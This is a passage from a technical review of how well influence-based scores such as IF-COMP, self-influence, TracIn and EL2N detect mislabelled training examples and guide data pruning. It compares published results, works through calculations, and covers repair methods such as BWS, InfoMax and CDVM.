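A direct test of self-influence would compare an example's own loss in networks trained with and without it. The memorization scores of Feldman and Zhang make this comparison with accuracy instead of loss, and the LiRA attack makes it with loss, so the mixed results for last-layer leverage are more relevant here than any LDS. Networks trained for an LDS test could also be used for this comparison. If each network is trained on a random half of the data, each training picture is missing from about half of the networks, or around 6,000 of the 12,000 that Vary and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Researchers who record the losses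 on the training pictures as well as the test pictures could check self-influence without any extra training.

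## Tests on wrongly labelled training data

Most tests of self-influence and IF-COMP use known label errors instead of retraining. This takes much less compute than training hundreds of networks. These tests measure how useful a score is for cleaning data, but not whether it predicts what would happen if an example were left out of training.

### Kinds of label noise

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of label noise. In uniform noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong. In class-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the true class, so trucks might often be labelled as cars while frogs are rarely mislabelled. In instance-dependent noise, the chance depends on the example itself, such as whether the picture is blurred.

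Uniform noise is usually the easiest to detect. If a hundred frog images get random wrong labels, those labels are spread over nine other classes and form no pattern. But if people tend to label small, blurred frogs "bird", the errors form a pattern that a network can learn. Automatic labelling can cause the same problem, because a rule that marks every message containing the word "prize" as spam makes the same mistake each time. George and colleagues therefore include both uniform noise and errors from labelling rules in their benchmark of detection methods for text and tabular data.

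All detection methods that examine a trained model assume that the model treats right and wrong labels differently. George and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail if there is too much noise for the model to find any regularity, or if the model is not suited to the structure of the noise.

### The IF-COMP experiment

Ng and colleagues tested five scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four types of label noise. Two types are instance-dependent. "Human" noise replaces all the labels with those of a single human annotator, and "data-dependent" noise adds artificial errors that depend on the features of the picture. "Asymmetric" noise is class-dependent and changes 30% of labels to a fixed, similar class. "Symmetric" noise is uniform and changes 60% of labels to another class at random.

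They trained a ResNet-18 on each noisy dataset. IF-COMP and self-influence (Self-IF) used this one network and the same EK-FAC fit, which they computed from the noisy data. TracIn used ten checkpoints, and GraNd and EL2N used ten other networks trained for 20 epochs each. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Noise | TracIn | EL2N | GraNd | Self-IF | IF-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human | 90.50 | 73.38 | 70.53 | 95.38 | 96.86 |
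| CIFAR-10, data-dependent | 49.13 | 52.18 | 51.30 | 55.77 | 88.07 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 30% | 70.98 | 51.53 | 50.48 | 87.30 | 95.69 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 64.40 | 51.61 | 50.52 | 43.16 | 97.83 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 50.01 | 49.79 | 50.52 | 49.81 | 49.52 |
| CIFAR-100, data-dependent | 50.25 | 50.51 | 50.07 | 50.29 | 50.30 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 30% | 58.25 | 56.30 | 52.26 | 72.15 | 79.39 |
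| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 57.95 | 55.45 | 50.16 | 58.40 | 95.21 |

IF-COMP has the highest AUROC in every row except the two where all five scores are at chance level. On human noise in CIFAR-10, it is only 1.5 points ahead of Self-IF. The table has no error bars, so we can't tell whether another training run would reverse their order. The differences on data-dependent and symmetric noise are 32 and 55 points, which are too large to attribute to variation between runs.

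Self-IF scored 43.16% on symmetric noise, so it tended to rank correct labels above wrong ones, while TracIn scored 64.40%. This is the only CIFAR-10 row in which the earlier checkpoints gave TracIn an advantage over self-influence.

### Error early, complexity late

To see what the two parts of IF-COMP contribute, Ng and colleagues trained a network to convergence on CIFAR-10 with human labels. They saved it every five epochs and computed the AUROC of the error, the parametric complexity and their sum.

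Early in training, the network had learned the general patterns but had not yet fitted most of the wrong labels. Its error on those labels was high enough to separate them well from the correct ones. Later, the network memorised the wrong labels, so their error fell, but their parametric complexity rose. The sum of error and parametric complexity kept a high AUROC throughout.

The late stage matters most for someone with a downloaded model, because a fully trained network has often memorised its wrong labels. The plain loss is then poor at identifying them, but the parametric complexity still contains a usable signal. This is the best evidence that IF-COMP can recover information from a final model that simpler scores miss. But it comes from one dataset with one type of noise, and the signal appeared only at a high temperature.

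The source of the large gains in the results table is less clear, because the table has no row for the plain loss of the same network. A simple calculation suggests that the loss alone could do very well on symmetric noise. Suppose a network has learned the overall pattern of the 60% noise but has memorised no individual label. It gives the true class of a picture a probability of 0.4 and each of the nine others 0.067. The loss is then 0.92 for every right label and 2.71 for every wrong one, so it separates them with an AUROC of 100%. The parametric complexity would add nothing here, because it depends on the recorded label only if the network has memorised it.

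Real networks are more complicated, but most of IF-COMP's 97.83% may well come from the error term. The CIFAR-100 results also suggest this. Ng and colleagues used β = 1 there, the setting at which parametric complexity had added nothing on CIFAR-10, and IF-COMP still reached 95.21% on symmetric noise.

The same calculation makes EL2N's poor results puzzling. EL2N is the length of the error vector, which would be 0.63 for every right label and 1.03 for every wrong one, so it should also separate them perfectly. Ng and colleagues measured it after 20 epochs, before a network should have fitted most wrong labels, and averaged it over ten networks. Yet its AUROC was 51.61% on symmetric noise and only 73.38% on human noise, where their own analysis found early errors easy to distinguish. Something about those short runs or the way the scores were computed may have put EL2N at a disadvantage,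 so IF-COMP's lead over the methods that use several runs is weaker evidence than it looks.

The result for Self-IF on symmetric noise could also depend on the β used for its gradients, which Ng and colleagues do not specify. Self-IF shared its EK-FAC fit with IF-COMP, which used β = 0.001 on CIFAR-10. If the Self-IF gradients used this β too, the scaled probabilities would all be close to 0.1. The error would then be about 0.9 on the recorded label and 0.1 on each of the others, whether the label was right or wrong, so most of the information in the error would be lost.

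### Clean data and temperature as extra information

Ng and colleagues describe IF-COMP as needing no extra checkpoints, and the calculation does use only one set of parameters. In the experiment, however, they chose those parameters by early stopping. They monitored accuracy on a clean validation set of separate, correctly labelled pictures and stopped training when accuracy no longer improved.

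Early stopping requires correct labels and a choice of checkpoints from the training run, which the user of a downloaded model may not have. The chosen checkpoint is also a favourable one, because accuracy on clean data tends to fall once a network starts to memorise wrong labels.

In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) show how much this choice can matter. They trained a ResNet-34 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10N, which contains human labels for the CIFAR-10 pictures. "Aggregate" combines the labels of several people, "Random" uses one person's label for each picture, and "Worst" uses a wrong label if anyone gave one. They then computed each training picture's influence on the loss over a clean validation set and treated the most harmful pictures as suspected label errors. The table compares the final network with the best checkpoint,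 again by AUROC in percent.

| Labels | LiSSA, final | LiSSA, best checkpoint | EK-FAC, final | EK-FAC, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 59.7 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 70.0 |
| Random | 59.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 81.6 |
| Worst | 65.8 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 80.2 |

The best checkpoint improved the AUROC by 4 to 14 points. Ye and colleagues selected it by how well it detected the wrong labels, so these gains are upper limits for a user who doesn't know which labels are wrong. They also found that detection followed validation accuracy closely during training, which suggests that using accuracy on clean data to decide when to stop would achieve much of the gain.

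These figures are for influence on a validation set. IF-COMP may depend less on the stopping point, since in the component analysis it still worked after the network had converged. Ng and colleagues do not report the same check for the other types of noise, so it is unknown whether the 88.07% on data-dependent noise would hold in a fully trained network.

The temperature is a second piece of outside information. Ng and colleagues reused the β values they had tuned to detect unfamiliar pictures and do not explain why these values suit label errors.

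The best method can depend on how much clean data a user has, because that data may be useful for more than choosing a stopping point. George and colleagues account for this in their benchmark by selecting each method's settings once with a clean validation set and once with a noisy one.

### Chance level on CIFAR-100

All five methods failed on the human and data-dependent noise in CIFAR-100, with all ten AUROC values between 49.52% and 50.52%. If 20,000 of the 50,000 labels were wrong, the AUROC of a purely random ranking would have a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, so the methods' rankings look unrelated to which labels are wrong. Many of the 100 classes look alike, which may make human errors hard to find, but difficulty alone probably doesn't explain results this close to 50%. A network that has learned anything about the classes should on average give wrong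 labels lower probabilities than right ones, so even a weak score would normally do a little better.

Ye and colleagues tested several scores on CIFAR-100N, the collection of human labels for CIFAR-100. The table gives the averages over three training runs.

| Score | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DataInf | Final network | 53.7 |
| TracIn | Five checkpoints | 56.1 |
| LiSSA | Final network | 57.5 |
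| EK-FAC | Final network | 60.3 |
| VM | Network tuned further on clean data | 89.8 |
| GEX | 32 copies tuned further on clean data | 90.2 |
| FVM | Network tuned further on clean data, with a search for a flat minimum | 90.8 |

The first four scores did poorly, though better than chance. The last three found most of the errors, so human labelling mistakes in CIFAR-100 are detectable.

VM is an especially useful comparison because it uses the same formula as self-influence. But Ye and colleagues first train the finished network for another 1,000 steps on the clean validation set, then compute the gradient at the new parameters and the curvature from the validation data. With these changes, the same kind of score that was at chance level for Ng and colleagues reached almost 90%.

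Further training on clean data probably helps because the network partly unlearns the wrong labels it had memorised, which makes their gradients large again. If so, the plain loss of the tuned network might detect wrong labels nearly as well. Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement to flat minima, where the validation loss changes little when the parameters move. But FVM, which searches for a flat minimum, beat VM by only one point on CIFAR-100N and at most one point on CIFAR-10N, so most of the improvement must come from something the two methods share.

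VM and FVM need no earlier checkpoints or retraining from scratch, but they do need some correct labels. The main experiments used 10,000. With only 1,000, FVM's AUROC on the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N fell from 96.5% to 93.7%, so a company could get most of the benefit by checking 1,000 labels by hand.

It is still unclear why Ng and colleagues got almost exactly 50%. Their smaller network is unlikely to have removed all of the signal, and early stopping should have made the errors easier to find. Their table suggests that the source of the labels may matter. In CIFAR-100, at least some of the scores detected the asymmetric and symmetric noise that Ng and colleagues generated themselves, but none detected the errors in the human and data-dependent labels that they downloaded from other researchers' repositories. If the list of which labels were wrong had been in a different order from the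 pictures, every score would have had an AUROC of about 50%.

This is only a guess, and the downloaded noise caused no such problem on CIFAR-10. A simple check would be to score the pictures by the plain loss of the CIFAR-100 networks. If the loss also had an AUROC of 50% while the networks classified clean pictures reasonably well, the list of errors would be the likely cause. In any case, these two rows are poor evidence that one-model scores cannot find human errors in CIFAR-100, and equally poor evidence about TracIn, GraNd and EL2N.

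### Digits, X-rays and short texts

Other tests show how much the result depends on the task and on how researchers compute the score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) gave random wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST digits and trained a small network on the data. They ranked the training examples by self-influence and measured recall, the share of all wrong labels found after checking a given part of the list. Average recall over the list was about four points lower for influence functions than for TracIn. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gap was about 14 points.

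Ng and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10 for every type of noise except symmetric noise, which is also random. In both papers, then, TracIn has an advantage over self-influence when the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 are random. A likely reason is that a network takes a long time to fit random labels, so their gradients stay large at many checkpoints and shrink only near the end of training.

The method that Panda and colleagues propose, f-INE, treats influence as a statistical test. After each epoch, it compares the gradients of random batches that include an example with those of batches that leave it out. It also subtracts the corresponding values from a second, auxiliary network to reduce the dependence between epochs. This gives two sets of numbers, and the score measures how easily one can tell them apart:

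μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b).

Here a and b are the false-alarm and miss rates, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% give μ = 2.5. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, f-INE found labelling errors about as well as TracIn. f-INE needs gradients from the whole training run and a second network, so it is not a one-model score.

Panda and colleagues also show that a single run can be misleading. They trained a network twice on part of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two pictures of the digit 1. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each gave the first of these pictures very different scores in the two runs. Such changes can occur even when AUROC is high, because AUROC measures the ranking as a whole rather than the position of any one example.

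Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, studied labelling errors that affect only one class. They trained a small network to tell 4s from 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. For each training picture, they averaged its influence on the test pictures the network got wrong, using only the diagonal of the Hessian. At one threshold, the score flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and 0.4% of the right ones. That is roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 42 right ones, so about 96% of the flagged pictures were mislabelled.

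This result is impressive for such a crude approximation, but the task was favourable. Jørgensen and colleagues chose the network design that was most sensitive to the wrong labels, and they used a correctly labelled test set to identify which predictions were wrong.

The method did worse on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues took scans labelled as showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and changed 20% of those labels to "no effusion". Wrongly labelled scans again tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled scans. For one misclassified test scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had wrong labels, which the researchers consider more than chance would produce. But if about a tenth of all the labels were wrong, a random choice of ten scans would include at least three wrong ones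 7% of the time, so this case is weak evidence. The researchers suspect that using only the last layer's curvature made the scores less reliable.

With text, results can range from good to chance level depending on the solver. In *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025) flipped 20% of the labels in several two-class language tasks and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on each. They scored the training examples by their influence on validation loss. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs for four of the tasks.

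| Score | MRPC (paraphrases) | QNLI (answers) | QQP (duplicate questions) | SST-2 (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, full gradients | 83.2 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| LiSSA, ten steps | 66.5 | 49.8 | 57.8 | 50.9 |
| Gradient product | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.6 | 81.4 |
| DataInf | 78.9 | 75.3 | 72.3 | 93.4 |
| Influence function, 16 random gradient entries | 82.5 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 93.5 |

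LiSSA performed at chance on QNLI and SST-2, although it approximates the same influence function that reached about 80% with full gradients. Its ten steps were probably too few, so its failure doesn't show whether influence can identify the errors. The scores also varied a lot between runs in some settings. When the fine-tuning used larger added matrices, the standard deviation of most scores on SST-2 was close to 20 points.

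### Rare examples and label errors

Suppose the only white frog in a dataset looks more like the white birds than like the other frogs. Its self-influence is high because the network would classify it as a bird if trained without it. A white bird mislabelled as a frog would have a high score for the same reason. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a label is wrong, because the gradients and curvature used to compute it contain no information about which label is correct.

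George and colleagues distinguish four situations. If there are many similar examples and nearly all have the same label, an exception is probably mislabelled. If there are many and the labels are evenly divided, there is no good reason to call either label wrong. If there are few similar examples but they all have the same label, a different label is suspicious, though the evidence is thin. If there are few and their labels differ, the examples may lie near a boundary between two classes, or the true label may be uncertain. Without further assumptions, no detection method can be expected to distinguish these last two possibilities.

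It can be unclear whether a label is wrong. If 99% of examples that look a certain way belong to one class and 1% to another, the 1% have unusual but correct labels. George and colleagues define a label as wrong if its true probability, given the input, is below a chosen threshold, so with a threshold of 2%, these examples would count as mislabelled. They consider the definition reasonable when the aim is high accuracy on typical data, but unsuitable when the aim is to serve underrepresented groups.

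AUROC can hide this problem almost completely. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 labels are wrong, that another 1,000 examples are rare but correctly labelled, and that a score ranks these 1,500 examples in random order above all the others. The AUROC is 99%, even though two thirds of the top 1,500 examples have correct labels. Deleting all 1,500 would remove every rare example along with the errors.

Rare examples near the top of the ranking are harder to notice in tests with many planted errors. If 60% of the labels are wrong, even a random selection consists mostly of errors, and the rare examples are a small minority at the top of the list. Average precision is more informative because it depends on the share of top-ranked labels that are wrong. In tests by Ye and colleagues, FVM had an AUROC of 96% to 97% on all three sets of CIFAR-10N labels. Its average precision was 95% on the "Worst" labels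 but only 80% on the "Aggregate" labels, which contain far fewer errors. Carefully prepared datasets are more like the "Aggregate" case.

Some of the chest X-rays that Jørgensen and colleagues found to be most harmful had odd patterns or artefacts, and a radiologist would have to check whether their labels were wrong. For medical data, using the scores to choose examples for expert review is safer than automatically deleting the highest-scoring ones.

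### Detection without accurate influence

A score can find label errors without accurately measuring what would happen if an example were removed. For example, the plain loss can find them early in training, even though it is not an estimate of influence.

Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri kept only 16 randomly chosen entries of each gradient. The resulting scores detected wrong labels about as well as full gradients on three of the four tasks, and better on SST-2. This suggests that detecting wrong labels may require little information. Predicting the exact effect of removing one example would presumably require much more.

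Ye and colleagues tuned their network on clean data, then computed the standard influence of each training picture on the validation loss. This score had an AUROC of only 41.5% on the "Worst" labels, because the validation gradients were close to zero after tuning. When they kept the same estimate of how the parameters would change but replaced the linear estimate of the change in loss with a quadratic one, the AUROC rose to 95.9%. The quadratic score detects wrong labels because they would move the parameters further, but it is always positive, so its sign cannot show whether a picture helps or harms the network.

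An accurate measure of influence can also be poor at detecting wrong labels. Wei and colleagues found this on income data when they used the measured effects of further training to look for flipped labels. A wrong label may have little effect on the network's predictions if many other examples support the right answer, and a correct label may have a large effect if no other example is like it.

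## Tests of data pruning on images: scores against random selection

A score can find label errors if it ranks the bad examples near the top, but a score used for pruning has to select examples that work well together as a training set. Researchers test this by scoring the whole training set, discarding the lowest-scoring examples, and training networks on the rest from new random parameters. They then compare these networks' accuracy on test images with that of networks trained on a random subset of the same size.

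These tests measure how useful a subset is, but not how much computation it saves. Most scores need a network that has already trained on all the data, at least for a while, so pruning saves computation overall only if people train on the subset many times. Paul and colleagues used the same number of training steps for every subset size in their tests of GraNd and EL2N, so a network with half the data trained on each picture twice as often and took just as long to train.

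### GraNd and EL2N

In the best-known success, Paul and colleagues dropped the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores and got slightly better test accuracy than with the full set. CIFAR-100 was harder to prune. They could remove a quarter of it, and they report a 1% loss of accuracy in one part of the paper and no loss in another.

Later researchers tested much smaller subsets. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* that ResNet-18 reached 95.5% test accuracy when trained on all of CIFAR-10 and 78.7% on all of CIFAR-100, and that ResNet-34 reached 73.1% on all of ImageNet.

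| Share kept | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, EL2N | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, EL2N | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.3 | 95.4 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 94.8 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| 30% | 90.9 | 89.2 | 65.3 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 88.0 | 78.6 | 57.4 | 24.8 | 62.5 | 31.2 |
| 10% | 79.0 | 30.3 | 44.8 | 11.8 | 52.3 | 12.9 |

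EL2N does slightly better than random selection when most of the data is kept, but far worse when little is kept. With half of CIFAR-10, it beats random selection but falls 0.7 points short of training on the full set, so the original result holds only approximately here.

GraNd fails in the same way. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 along with two other scores, one based on the network's uncertainty and one on how little a picture must change before the network's answer changes. They computed all three after one or five epochs. When they kept less than about 30% of the data, the scores generally did worse than random selection, though the score based on changes to the picture sometimes came close.

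The fraction of data kept at which a score starts to do worse than random selection depends on the dataset. Choi, Ki and Chung (2024), in *BWS*, ranked images by forgetting score, which counts how often a network misclassified an image during training after having classified it correctly. Keeping the highest-scoring images beat random selection on ImageNet when they kept 20% or more, and on CIFAR-10 at 40% or more. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than random selection at 50% and better at 75%.

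### IF-COMP and self-influence

Ng and colleagues tested IF-COMP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. They kept the images with the highest complexity and trained five networks with different random seeds on each pruned dataset. They repeated this with Self-IF, TracIn, GraNd and EL2N scores, computed as in their label-error tests. On both datasets, IF-COMP performed about as well as the other scores, including those that need earlier checkpoints or extra runs.

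The only clear difference appeared on CIFAR-100 at the highest levels of pruning, where IF-COMP and Self-IF did better than TracIn, GraNd and EL2N. Ng and colleagues write in the text that "all methods perform worse than random", but in the figure caption they write that IF-COMP and Self-IF "outperform baselines that perform worse than random", which describes only the other three as worse than random.

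The two wordings are compatible, because a score can beat TracIn and still lose to a random subset. According to an explicit statement in the text, IF-COMP did not beat random selection, and nothing in the caption contradicts this, so the safer reading is that both one-model scores lost too, by a smaller margin. The results appear only as curves, without a table of accuracies. The five seeds show how much the retrained networks vary, but not how much the ranking would change if the scores came from a different trained network.

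Ng and colleagues do not report separate pruning results for IF-COMP's error term and its parametric complexity, which ignores the recorded label. An experiment by Paul and colleagues suggests that the error term may matter more. They used several scores to choose which half of CIFAR-10 to keep. Three of the scores ignored the labels, and only the scores that used the labels clearly beat random selection. One of the three label-free scores was the sum of the squared lengths of the logit gradients. Parametric complexity would roughly reduce to this sum if it left out the curvature matrix and weighted every label equally. The curvature matrix could make a large difference, so the experiment is only weak evidence about IF-COMP.

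### The theorem on score-based pruning

Ayed and Hayou prove that some of these failures would remain even with unlimited data. They consider any method that gives each example a score g(x, y) and keeps a fixed share r of the data, those with the best scores. As the dataset grows, the cutoff settles at a fixed value. The method then keeps every example in one region A of the data and none outside it. Training should minimise the average loss over all data,

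E[L(z; θ)],

but in the limit it minimises

E[L(z; θ) | z in A].

Collecting more data improves the estimate of the second average, which is the wrong one, whereas a random subset gives an estimate of the first.

Their main theorem is about problems with two classes. It makes these assumptions:

- The score is a fixed, continuous function, and ties are negligible.
- The score depends on the label, at some input where both labels can really occur.
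- The family of models is rich enough, as it is for a sufficiently large neural network.
- Training finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the examples it gets.
- The loss is zero only for a perfect prediction, and for any mixture of the two labels there is one best prediction, which rises with the share of 1s. The usual classification loss meets this condition.

Under these assumptions, there is some share r₀ for which keeping r₀ or less of the data by score gives a model with a higher expected loss than the best one in the family, however large the original dataset. Random selection approaches the best model as the dataset grows, so it eventually gives a lower expected loss than selection by score.

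A one-dimensional version of an example in the paper shows how bad this can get. In this version, x is spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and 0 otherwise. At x = 2, the label is 1 with probability 0.88. The best rule predicts 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, and is right 75% of the time. Pruning then scores every example by the size of the best model's error, as EL2N does, and keeps the examples with the highest scores.

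Examples with the less likely label always have errors above 0.5, while the rest have errors below 0.5. About 25% of the examples have the less likely label, so keeping only the 25% or fewer with the largest errors leaves no others. The remaining examples all have label 0 when x is positive and label 1 when x is negative. A model trained on them learns the reverse of the right rule and is correct only 25% of the time. The fitted slope has the wrong sign once the share kept drops below about 57%. A random 25% of a large dataset would give almost exactly the right slope.

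This example has far more label noise than CIFAR-10. The theorem itself requires some noise, since both labels must be possible for at least one input, and it gives no value for r₀, which could be tiny for a realistic network. Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that the networks the theorem covers may be unrealistically large, and that their method does not handle the case where the number of parameters grows with the number of examples.

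Another of their theorems does not require the score to use labels. It shows that, for almost any model and any score, pruning fails on some distribution of data. The proof constructs such a distribution by placing most of the data around a point with a poor score, so heavy pruning discards nearly all the typical examples. This rules out a score that is safe for all datasets, but it does not show that pruning fails on photographs.

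Self-influence and IF-COMP do not quite fit the first assumption, because they depend on the rest of the training set through the trained parameters and the curvature matrix. The parameters and matrix would probably stabilize as the data grew, and the argument would then apply to these scores too, but the theorem does not prove this.

### Hard examples with correct labels

Keeping only hard examples can fail even when every label is right. Choi and colleagues analyse a linear model with d features in which the label is the sign of the first feature. An example is hard if that feature, x₁, is close to zero. The larger the weight that training gives to this feature, the better they consider the model. When there are very few examples, the weight is roughly

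Σ |x₁|,

and when there are very many, it is roughly

Σ |x₁| / Σ |x₁|².

If we replace the examples with ones ten times closer to the boundary, the weight becomes ten times smaller in the first case and ten times larger in the second. Easy examples are therefore better for a small subset and hard ones for a large subset, which matches the pattern in the pruning results.

The proof leaves a wide gap between the two cases. With 512 features, the size of a ResNet-18's last hidden layer, the first formula requires far fewer than about 9 examples and the second requires far more than about 1.6 million. All the CIFAR subsets fall in between. Choi and colleagues expect the change actually occurs when the number of examples is close to the number of features, and they report simulations that support this.

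In a more direct test on CIFAR-10, they sorted the pictures by forgetting score, split them into five equal groups, trained a ResNet-18 on each group and tested it on all five. The network trained on the second-hardest group did well on that group and on the three easier ones. The network trained on the hardest group did much worse on all the easier groups. It had also failed to learn useful features. The spread of its features within a class, relative to the spread between classes, was 9.33, compared with 1.68 for the network trained on the second-hardest group and 1.04 for one trained on the full dataset.

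A network can therefore learn about easy pictures from hard ones, but only up to a point. Leaving out whole kinds of picture can cause the same problem, and Paul and colleagues prefer this explanation for the sharp drop in accuracy in their own experiments.

### Redundant examples and wrong labels

A score that rates each example separately cannot account for which other examples will remain. Tan and colleagues describe two identical images with equally high scores. A score-based method keeps both, though the second adds almost nothing.

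The opposite mistake is to discard all copies of something important. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) illustrates this with eight training points in four clusters of three, two, two and one. The model classifies the test points around a cluster correctly if it has trained on at least one point from that cluster. Leave-one-out influence is therefore zero for every point except the one alone in its cluster, so it cannot rank the other seven. The Shapley value divides a cluster's contribution among its members. If all clusters matter equally, points in the largest cluster get the lowest values, and pruning the lowest-valued points first removes that whole cluster before any other.

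Parametric complexity has the same bias, because similar points share the parameters they determine. If each cluster determines one parameter, a point in a cluster of n scores about 1/n. The isolated point scores 1, the paired points 1/2 each, and the points in the group of three 1/3 each. If we keep the four highest-scoring of the eight points, we get the isolated point and three of the four paired points, but none from the group of three. On a test set with the same proportions as the training set, the model's accuracy is 62.5%. Choosing four points at random would give 80% accuracy on average, because a random choice rarely misses the group of three. Choosing one point from each cluster would give 100%.

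More accurate values do not solve this problem. On CIFAR-10, Brajovic and colleagues estimated Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values, once from 1,000 trained models and once from 10,000. Both versions beat random selection until about half of the data was removed. Beyond that, the 10,000-model version fell well below random selection, while the noisier 1,000-model version stayed slightly above it. Noise in the scores may have helped by making the selection more random.

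Wrong labels do more harm as the subset shrinks. Suppose 500 of 50,000 labels are wrong and a score ranks all of them near the top. The wrong labels make up 2% of the kept labels if half the data remains, but 10% if only a tenth remains. The better a score is at finding label errors, the more of them it keeps, so IF-COMP's success at finding them is a disadvantage here.

Results from Paul and colleagues fit this account. When they kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset excluded roughly 500 of the images with the highest EL2N scores. It excluded more when they randomised 10% of the labels. When they kept 50% of the original dataset, excluding the highest-scoring images no longer helped. Wrong labels only partly explain why excluding these images can help, because some were correctly labelled but blurred or taken from odd angles.

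### Repairs: what the score adds and what the selection rule adds

Researchers have tried to fix score-based pruning by changing how they select examples once they have the scores. Ayed and Hayou made the simplest change, which is to fill part of the subset at random from the rejected examples. If a share α of the subset comes from the score, each random example gets the weight

(1 − αr) / ((1 − α)r)

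in training, to make up for all the rejected examples it represents. With r = 10% and α = 90%, each random example counts 91 times as much as one that the score selected. This removes the bias described by the theorem, but it doesn't make the score useful. In a 20-dimensional version of the example above, plain random selection still did better when they kept 10% of the data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the mixture beat random selection for some values of α, but not always by a significant margin, and a user would not know the best α in advance.

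Three other repairs gave clearer gains. The table compares each with random selection and with a simple ranking of the same general kind, again as test accuracy in percent.

| Repair | Tested by | Data | Share kept | Random | Simple ranking | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle window | Choi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 78.4 | 54.3 (forgetting) | 82.3 |
| Penalty for similarity | Tan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 79.0 | 30.3 (EL2N) | 89.1 |
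| Penalty for similarity | Tan and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 10% | 44.8 | 11.8 (EL2N) | 58.7 |
| Limit on support per picture | Brajovic and colleagues | Small part of CIFAR-10 | 5% | 31.5 | 33.2 (Banzhaf) | 43.1 |

BWS (best window selection) sorts the examples from hardest to easiest and keeps one continuous window of the list, which need not start with the hardest. To choose the window, it trains a network briefly on a random subset and uses that network's features to fit a linear classifier to each candidate window. It then picks the window whose classifier does best on the whole training set. To keep 10% of CIFAR-10, BWS skipped the hardest 55% of the images and took the next 10%. To keep 40%, it skipped only the hardest 5%, and to keep 50% or more, it skipped none.

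BWS beat random selection by 3.9 points with 10% of the data and by 1.9 points with 40%. At 40%, keeping the most-forgotten pictures already beat random selection by 1.8 points, so the score accounted for nearly all of the gain. At 10%, keeping the most-forgotten pictures did 24 points worse than random selection, and moving the window along the ranking made up the whole deficit. The exact order within the ranking mattered little at 10%. When Choi and colleagues drew pictures at random from a window twice as wide, the best result was only 0.3 points lower than with the best ordinary window.

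**A penalty for similarity.** InfoMax, the method of Tan and colleagues, chooses the subset S that maximises

Σ I(i) − α Σ K(i, j),

where the first sum adds up the scores I of the examples in S and the second adds up the similarities K between pairs of them. Two identical pictures still count twice in the first sum, but the second sum takes some of that away. Solving this exactly is impractical for large datasets, so InfoMax uses an approximate solver and considers only each picture's five nearest neighbours.

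With 10% of the data, InfoMax beat random selection by 10.1 points on CIFAR-10, 13.9 on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet. EL2N alone did much worse than random selection on all three. So did k-center, which ignores the scores and spreads its choices as widely as possible; on CIFAR-10 it fell 10.6 points below random selection. The gain therefore seems to come from combining scores with spread, but k-center differs from InfoMax's own penalty, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two effects.

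A simpler method, CCS, achieved most of the same margin. It divides the range of scores into bins and draws examples at random from each bin, without comparing images. In tests by Tan and colleagues, CCS beat random selection by 7.9, 12.5 and 5.0 points on the three datasets. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping examples of every difficulty, and the similarity penalty adds one to two points. However, CCS needs tuning, and Choi and colleagues report that BWS beat it at almost every subset size.

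InfoMax also worked without a network trained on the dataset. Tan and colleagues took features from DINO, a public image model, and scored each picture by its distance from the centre of its cluster. With 10% of the data, this version beat random selection by 8.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.4 on CIFAR-100. Most of InfoMax's margin over random selection therefore required no information about how a network had learned these pictures. Ranking by the same distance alone gave 42.9% on CIFAR-10, well below random selection.

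**A limit on support per picture.** Brajovic and colleagues start from a table T, in which Tᵢⱼ estimates how much training example i helps a model classify validation picture j correctly. For any subset, the support for picture j is

vⱼ = Σ Tᵢⱼ,

added up over the examples in the subset. Their method, CDVM, looks for the subset of a given size that maximises

α Σ vⱼ − (1 − α) Σ max(vⱼ − κ, 0).

With α = 0.5, support for a picture beyond the limit κ adds nothing. Adding support to a picture that has little therefore counts for more than adding it to one already supported, so the method tends to keep at least one example from each cluster.

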